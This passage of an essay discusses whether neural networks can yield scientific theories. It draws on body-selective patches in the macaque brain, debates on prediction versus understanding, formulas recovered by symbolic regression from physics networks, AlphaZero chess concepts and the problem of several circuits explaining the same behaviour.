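The early layer has similar activations for bodies that face the same way, while the late layer has similar activations for bodies in the same posture. The patch's distances correlate at 0.94 with the late layer's and at about zero with the early layer's, so the patch matches the late layer.

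In the actual data, the progression from the middle to the anterior patch also followed the reverse of graphics. The Body Inference Network reproduced this progression better than the leading vision models, which included networks trained on labelled pictures and networks trained without labels. None of those models followed the reverse of graphics.

### What the training goal explains

Comparing networks with different training goals can provide evidence about whether brains recover bodies the way the Body Inference Network does, and about why responses change from one patch to the next. The network's accuracy score wouldn't show either. If only the networks that learned to recover three-dimensional bodies develop the same sequence as the brain, this suggests that the patches have that sequence because they recover three-dimensional bodies too. This explanation is at the top of Marr's three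 levels, and it doesn't require interpreting the network's weights, because the researchers chose the training goal.

Other findings fit this explanation. Viewpoint mostly gets in the way of naming objects, but the Body Inference Network has to output it. Raman and colleagues found that most anterior neurons still depend on viewpoint, and they point out that a body's direction can show whom a gesture is meant for. *Transformation of visual representations across ventral stream body-selective patches* also reports that the middle patch distinguishes bodies from other things better than the anterior one does, whereas one would expect a naming system to separate them more sharply at later stages.

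Raman and colleagues' models fitted the anterior neurons better when left and right views of a pose had the same coordinates, so many of these neurons seem to respond similarly to a monkey facing left and one facing right. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the brain recovers viewpoint, because a system that does so must distinguish mirror images, and nothing in a graphics program merges them. Other neurons might preserve the difference. Testing whether any layer of the Body Inference Network responds similarly to mirror images would show whether its training objective can produce this pattern.

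Comparing networks isolates the effect of the training goal only if the networks are otherwise alike. A network trained on rendered bodies may match brain responses to rendered bodies better because of its training images rather than its training goal. The best control is a network with the same layers and training images that is trained to classify the posture or identify the individual instead.

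Another goal may explain why body patches exist. Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity* describes a network with units that respond selectively to faces, scenes, bodies or words. Switching off the units for one category impaired recognition of some kinds of object much more than others. The network had learned by contrastive training, which rewards a network for producing similar activations for altered versions of the same picture and different activations for different pictures. Body-selective units can therefore develop without any training on poses, so the existence of body patches is no evidence for inverse graphics. This doesn't contradict Yilmaz and colleagues, who are asking what the patches compute about a body.

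Yilmaz's co-author Ilker Yildirim concludes more broadly that "the goal of vision is to establish a 3D understanding of an object". The experiment covered two brain areas and one kind of object, so it only partly supports this. *Evidence for efficient inverse graphics in the human brain* (Calbick, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) begins to test the idea on faces, using electrical recordings from people.

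### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A network can predict a neuron's responses without working anything like the brain. For example, Raman and colleagues also tried to predict their neurons' responses from AlexNet, an older network that learned to name objects and had no training on poses. AlexNet's third to fifth layers did as well as the keypoint model or slightly better, and the two models explained mostly the same variation. A good fit therefore can't show whether the neurons encode a skeleton or the kind of features that help to name objects, since both vary with the pose.

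The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. Coarse silhouettes of the monkey and AlexNet's first layer both predicted the responses less well than the keypoints did. But the test images were not very new. The researchers fitted each model on 648 images and tested it on the other 72. Every pose had 16 views, and 72 is not a multiple of 16, so at least some test poses must have appeared in the fitted images from other angles. Leaving out every view of a pose would be a harder test.

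The fitting procedure adds to the problem. With AlexNet, the researchers fitted 50 weights to each neuron, which can extract a useful signal from mostly unrelated activations. Zhu and colleagues warn that such reweighting could make completely different models predict brain activity about equally well, so they compared distances without fitting weights. This test is stricter, but it can underrate a good model because every joint or activation influences the distances equally, whether or not the brain area depends on it.

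AlexNet may do so well because body patch neurons seem to respond to shapes that are common in bodies but also occur elsewhere, and a network that names objects can learn those shapes too. Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels (2017), in *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, altered shapes step by step to find the ones that excited each neuron most. People judged only 40 per cent of the resulting shapes to be animal-like.

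In *Predictive Features in Deep Neural Network Models of Macaque Body Patch Selectivity*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) fitted a network to the responses of body-patch neurons and used gradients to find which parts of an image drove the predicted response. Because the gradients describe only the fitted network, researchers have to change those parts of the image and record from the neuron again to learn whether they affect its response.

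A network provides better evidence when it predicts something it wasn't fitted to. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026) compared monkeys that had learned to tell new objects apart with monkeys that hadn't. When network models of the visual system were given similar training, they changed in ways that matched the differences between the two groups. The researchers then used the models to predict two previously unknown effects of training. A network that resembled the trained brain only by accident would be much less likely to predict these effects correctly.

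Researchers could run a comparable test of the Body Inference Network with unusual pictures. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* considers two ways in which people might recognise shapes in pictures of objects under a cloth and in stark two-tone images. A large set of features learned from telling objects apart may be enough, or the brain may use an internal model of how scenes produce images. Researchers could show monkeys a crouching body under a sheet, which hides the fur and most of the outline. The results would strongly support inverse graphics if the anterior patch and the Body Inference Network both responded to the covered body much as they do to an uncovered crouching body, while a matched naming network did not.

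### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists who use networks to predict neural activity gain accuracy but lose understanding. One of her examples is the motor cortex, where an early model gives every neuron a preferred direction of movement. The model predicts movement by adding up these directions, weighted by how fast the neurons fire. If a neuron for "down" fires strongly and one for "left" fires moderately, anyone can tell that the arm will move down and slightly to the left. Some of the model's assumptions were false, but researchers used it for nearly three decades. Recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, now decode movements faster and more accurately, but nobody can make this kind of prediction from their weights.

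Vision research followed the same pattern. Simple models predicted how neurons respond to spots and bars of light but failed to predict their responses to natural images, which convolutional networks predict well.

Chirimuuta calls a model intelligible if scientists can recognise its typical consequences without an exact calculation. The older models were intelligible because they were nearly linear, had a known formula and explicit assumptions, and suggested a wiring diagram. She thinks neural networks lose this intelligibility permanently. Even if someone wrote out the function that a network computes, it would have too many nonlinear terms for anyone to see what changing one of them would do. The network also doesn't show why neurons compute this function rather than another. She concludes that understanding often comes from simplified models that are, strictly speaking, false.

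In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner agree that complex models are harder to understand, but reply that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, not the model. They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two numbers. He understands his model perfectly, but it predicts badly. Alice's model includes all five factors, and although she ignores one and sometimes mixes up the others' weights, her predictions are better. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does.

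This example is weak evidence against Chirimuuta's view because it measures understanding by the accuracy of predictions, and she claims that the two don't always go together. Alice also has a model whose parts correspond to known factors, which people lack when they train a network.

Crook and Kästner's other, stronger argument is that scientists rarely get their understanding from a single model and can learn by comparing networks they don't fully understand. One study they describe compared recurrent networks whose connections temporarily changed strength with networks whose connections didn't. Both kinds could remember items despite distractions, but the networks with changing connections coped better with losing some connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex. This is evidence about how such changes help memory, even though nobody has explained every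 weight.

Yilmaz and colleagues' comparison works the same way, and it suggests why the patches compute what they do. Chirimuuta's argument doesn't rule this out, because she limits her examples to networks that researchers use purely to fit a function, and the Body Inference Network is meant to represent stages of processing in the brain.

Raman and colleagues' results give some idea of how much less accurate an intelligible model has to be. Their keypoint model is linear, and a reader can tell from its weights that raising an arm will excite a particular neuron. In the middle patch, it was only slightly less accurate than the best layers of AlexNet. But all the images showed the same artificial monkey on a plain background, and Chirimuuta expects simple models to do well in such controlled conditions. Zhu and colleagues' pose models explained very little of the brain's response to everyday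 photographs. The keypoint model is also given the joint positions, whereas a brain has to find them in the image.

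## Turning a described network into a theory

Suppose researchers have named the features one pose network uses, worked out how its estimate of a hidden wrist depends on the elbow and shoulder, and confirmed the mechanism by changing activations and recording how the estimate moves. They now understand this network fairly well, but their findings all concern one set of weights, and they may still have no theory of how a flat photograph reveals a pose.

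Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. They call a model interpretable if people can follow or approximate how it reaches its output, and explainable if people can also connect its parts with knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, but it would no longer describe the planets correctly. They argue that a scientific discovery needs both interpretability and explainability.

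### Four requirements

A hypothetical finding shows what else a description would need to become a theory. Most people's wrists are narrower than the widest part of their forearms, and nearer things look larger. Suppose a network uses a rule that places the wrist nearer to the camera than the elbow if the wrist looks more than two thirds as wide as the forearm near the elbow.

A theory has to be short enough for a person to use. This rule is one sentence long. A list of five billion weights describes a network completely, but nobody can use it. Researchers could test a rule like this by giving it to people who have never used the network, asking them which end of the forearm the network will place nearer in a hundred new photographs, and comparing their answers with those of people who weren't given the rule.

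The rule also has to hold beyond the one network. Researchers could narrow the wrist in a photograph and see whether networks with other designs and training pictures change their estimates too. For the vision problem, it matters even more whether the rule gives the right depth when a person applies it, a test it could pass even if only one network had ever used it.

A theory should make new predictions that come true. Suppose the wrist is 24 cm nearer than the elbow and exactly two thirds as wide. With the elbow 2 m from the camera, the wrist looks $0.67 \times 2/1.76 \approx 0.76$ times as wide. At 10 m, the ratio is only 0.68, which is barely distinguishable from two thirds. We can therefore predict, as we could not from the accuracy score alone, that the network will more often confuse near and far in pictures taken from a distance with a zoom lens, even if the person is just as large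 in the crop.

Finally, a theory needs independent evidence that the world works as the network represents it. Here, measuring wrists and cuffs with a tape measure would be enough, since the rule fails if wrists vary too much in width or people wear loose cuffs. The suspected black-strip shortcut in the hand network shows why this evidence is necessary. The shortcut is short, might hold for other networks with the same training crops, and makes precise predictions, but it contains no information about hands.

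### Known and unknown theories

The researchers who looked for two-view geometry in VGGT already had a theory that met all four requirements. Someone looking for an unknown depth cue has nothing to train a probe on and no known answer to compare the result with.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the two tasks also call for different tools. Sparse autoencoders have done worse than simple methods at detecting a concept that researchers chose beforehand, but Peng and colleagues consider them well suited to listing candidates when nobody knows which concept matters. They call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer in advance, even if the concept itself is familiar. An autoencoder might therefore reveal that a pose network uses shadows, which would teach researchers something new about the network without adding to what they know about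 optics.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test of whether accurate prediction leads to a theory, because the right theory is short and well known. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the next position.

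Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to output the force on a planet. To find out what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different nonsensical formulas. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't include the distance. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

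The comparison model had an advantage over the transformer, which had only the orbits. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, and a planet's own mass cancels out of $ma = GMm/r^2$, so its orbit contains almost no information about that mass. The transformer could therefore hardly have got every force right. But this doesn't explain why three of the formulas ignored distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

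Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its internal map of space was too rough for computing distances. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network received. If it has only two, it can calculate the next one like this:

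$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2, \qquad a_t = -\frac{GM\,r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3}.$$

The terms $2r_t - r_{t-1}$ continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration $a_t$ bends it towards the sun. In networks given two past positions, a linear probe accounted for about 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force and about 90 per cent of the variation in the shape of the orbit. In networks given 100 past positions, it accounted for about 90 per cent for the force and 99.8 per cent for the shape. The networks given 100 positions seem to have fitted an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and their predictions were more accurate than those of the networks given two.

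Both methods are correct for a single planet and its sun. If another star passed by, the ellipse would no longer apply, but someone who knew the force law could still predict the orbit by adding the star's pull. The network that predicted best seems to have learned the less general description, so choosing a pose network by its score could also mean choosing one less useful for finding a theory. However, the evidence comes only from probes, and Liu and colleagues picked two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two.

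### Extracting a formula from a network

Symbolic regression doesn't require knowing the formula in advance, but the search becomes infeasible with many variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by training a network with separable parts and then fitting a formula to each part. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, fitting them separately means searching two billion formulas instead of $10^{18}$ combinations.

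Their network predicted how simulated particles accelerate. One part computed a message for each pair of particles, and another turned the sum of a particle's messages into its acceleration. Forces add up in the same way, so the messages could represent forces, but they didn't have to. In one simulation with an inverse-square force, the true forces accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the variation in the main components when the messages had 100 components and no restriction. When training penalised unnecessary components, the figure was 99 per cent. The penalty also usually made the predictions more accurate. Symbolic regression recovered several of the simulated force laws from compact messages like these, although it didn't always succeed.

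They then tried a problem with no known formula. In a simulated universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, they predicted how dense each clump's location was from the masses and positions of its neighbours. The new formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed one. It also has seven adjustable constants instead of three, so some improvement was to be expected. A harder test was to leave out the densest fifth of the clumps during training:

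| | Error on familiar clumps | Error on the omitted clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from the network | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar cases but much more accurate on unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that a short statement extracted from a network can be more general than the network. The formula has not met the fourth requirement, because the evidence comes from a simulation and Cranmer and colleagues left some of the formula's terms for later interpretation.

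Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to 30 years of recorded positions for 31 bodies in the real solar system. They withheld the masses, so the network had to estimate them during training, and its estimates were off by 9.1 per cent on average. The search tested over a hundred million formulas, and Newton's law of gravitation scored highest. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network's force calculation with this formula and estimated the masses again. The average error fell to 1.6 per cent, and the predicted orbits were more accurate than the network's.

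Beisbart describes this study as "explanation in, explanation out". That is fair for the laws of motion, which the designers built into the network, but they didn't build in how force depends on mass and distance. The masses are also a check of the fourth kind, because the researchers could compare them with known values that the network was never given.

Researchers could try the same with a network that lifts image keypoints into 3D. Its designers could give it one message and one adjustable number per bone, with the apparent length $l$ among the inputs. If the network uses foreshortening, symbolic regression should return something like $\Delta Z = \pm\sqrt{L^2 - l^2}$, and the adjustable numbers should match the bone lengths measured with a tape. This wouldn't work directly on a photograph, because nobody can search for formulas with 147,456 variables. Researchers would first have to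 find a few features, such as the shading along a sleeve, to use as the variables.

### New chess concepts for grandmasters

People can also learn from a network without deriving a formula from it. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the network represents many concepts chess players already use. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for concepts that players did not have.

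They compared the sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. A candidate concept was a direction $v$ in its activations that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations for the preferred sequence and $z_t^{-}$ those for a rejected one. For some concepts, which stand for something to avoid, the inequality is reversed. Many directions might satisfy this by accident or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore used example positions for each concept to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and checked whether it learned to choose the right moves in new positions. Their selection for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped another 27.1 per cent of the remainder because the activations from human games could represent them as well as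 those from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each player had four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, so each score is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles. Together, the four players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52.

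This is encouraging, because it is very hard to teach a top grandmaster anything about chess. But no comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, so the players may have learned its general style rather than particular concepts, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players also didn't have to state the concepts. In one example, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to its natural square, leaving a weakness in the opponent's position. Players have long known that trick, but Schut and colleagues thought the queen sacrifice it made possible a few moves later was new. The grandmasters seem to have learned to recognise such situations, which is closer to an engineer's feel for a network than to a theory.

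Researchers could run a similar experiment with bodies by showing people photographs that strongly activate one feature of a pose network, along with the limbs' true depths, and then testing how well they judge depth in new photographs. A second group would study randomly chosen photographs. If the first group improved more, the feature would probably contain usable information about depth, and the participants might be able to describe it. Measured depths would also be a better standard than the network's own answers.

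### Several mechanisms for the same behaviour

All this assumes that researchers can find out which mechanism a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, question whether the usual tests single out one mechanism. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

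The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every possible sub-network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these had about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logical steps. The researchers also started from two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. They intervened by replacing the supposed intermediate values and checking that the output changed as the algorithm required. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Passing an intervention test therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one.

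A pose network could raise the same problem. It might compute the depth of a wrist as $\sqrt{L^2 - l^2}$, or it might work out the forearm's angle, $\theta = \arccos(l/L)$, and then compute $L\sin\theta$. The two methods always give the same result, so the network's output for a photograph could never show which one it used.

One reply is that this often doesn't matter. If people can use either explanation to predict the output and work out how to change it, either will do. This fits the view of Williams and colleagues that several descriptions can be right. The reply works well for the wrist, because anyone who knows either formula understands foreshortening. It is less satisfying as an account of the network, because the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found have the same purpose and level of detail, so they conflict.

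Stricter tests might rule out more of these explanations. Researchers could require that an explanation account for every part of the network, with a reason given for anything left out. Preferring the smallest explanation wasn't enough in these experiments. Williams and colleagues also recommend studying unusual cases and patterns of failure for signs of a particular algorithm. The two wrist formulas agree in exact arithmetic, but a network only approximates them, and an error in its stored angle would affect the estimate differently from an error in its stored length.

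The problem may also shrink as tasks get larger. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many rival explanations can fit them. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A pose network has to locate 17 keypoints in hundreds of thousands of varied pictures. But enlarging the network without changing the task greatly increased the number of explanations, and pose networks are very large. Part of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

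Physicists accept a similar situation in mechanics, where two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, start from different quantities and make the same predictions. The rivals that matter most for a theory of vision are accounts that make different predictions about some photograph, such as an account based on a forearm's length and one based on its shading, because experiments can decide between them.

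### If there is no short theory

Part of pose estimation may be what Marr called a Type 2 problem, one that has no short theory. The rule for foreshortening can be written in one line, but common postures depend on what people happen to do, and Chen and Ramanan needed a library of poses to represent them.

*PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16,384 features of Boltz-2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and how strongly other molecules bind to them. A weighted sum of 291 features accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in predicted binding strength. At each of the two layers studied, most of the ten most influential features responded to the binding molecules, for which there were few labels, so the researchers could not match these features to specific concepts. The features are also associated with the network's predictions rather than with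 measured binding, so they are hypotheses for chemists to test.

A long list of features may still follow from a short theory. Someone who recorded the positions of planets without the concept of force would also have a long list. Gambhir and colleagues point out that explanations exist at different levels. A simulation based on Newtonian gravity can produce galaxies without explaining their particular shapes, and physicists then look for a simpler theory of the larger structures. A catalogue of sleeve and shadow features might likewise follow from a few facts about lighting.

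Researchers can get some evidence of whether a network's description amounts to a theory or a catalogue by plotting its accuracy against its length. In the solar-system study, the score that weighed accuracy against complexity was highest for Newton's law, and longer formulas didn't improve on it. If a few rules accounted for most of a pose network's depth estimates, and further rules added little, those few rules would be a short theory with some exceptions. If accuracy kept rising slowly with every added rule, a catalogue might be the best explanation available. Either result would depend on which variables the search included. A search that always returns some formula, as the one run on Vafa and colleagues' transformer did, can also make a catalogue look like a law.

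A catalogue can still meet most of the requirements, because researchers can test each entry on other networks, derive predictions from it and check it against measurements. It can also be short enough to use if only a few entries apply to the case. In the physiotherapy clinic, where arms are bare and the light is flat, the entries about sleeves and shadows are irrelevant, and the physiotherapist may need only the entries on foreshortening and occlusion and a list of the postures in her exercises.
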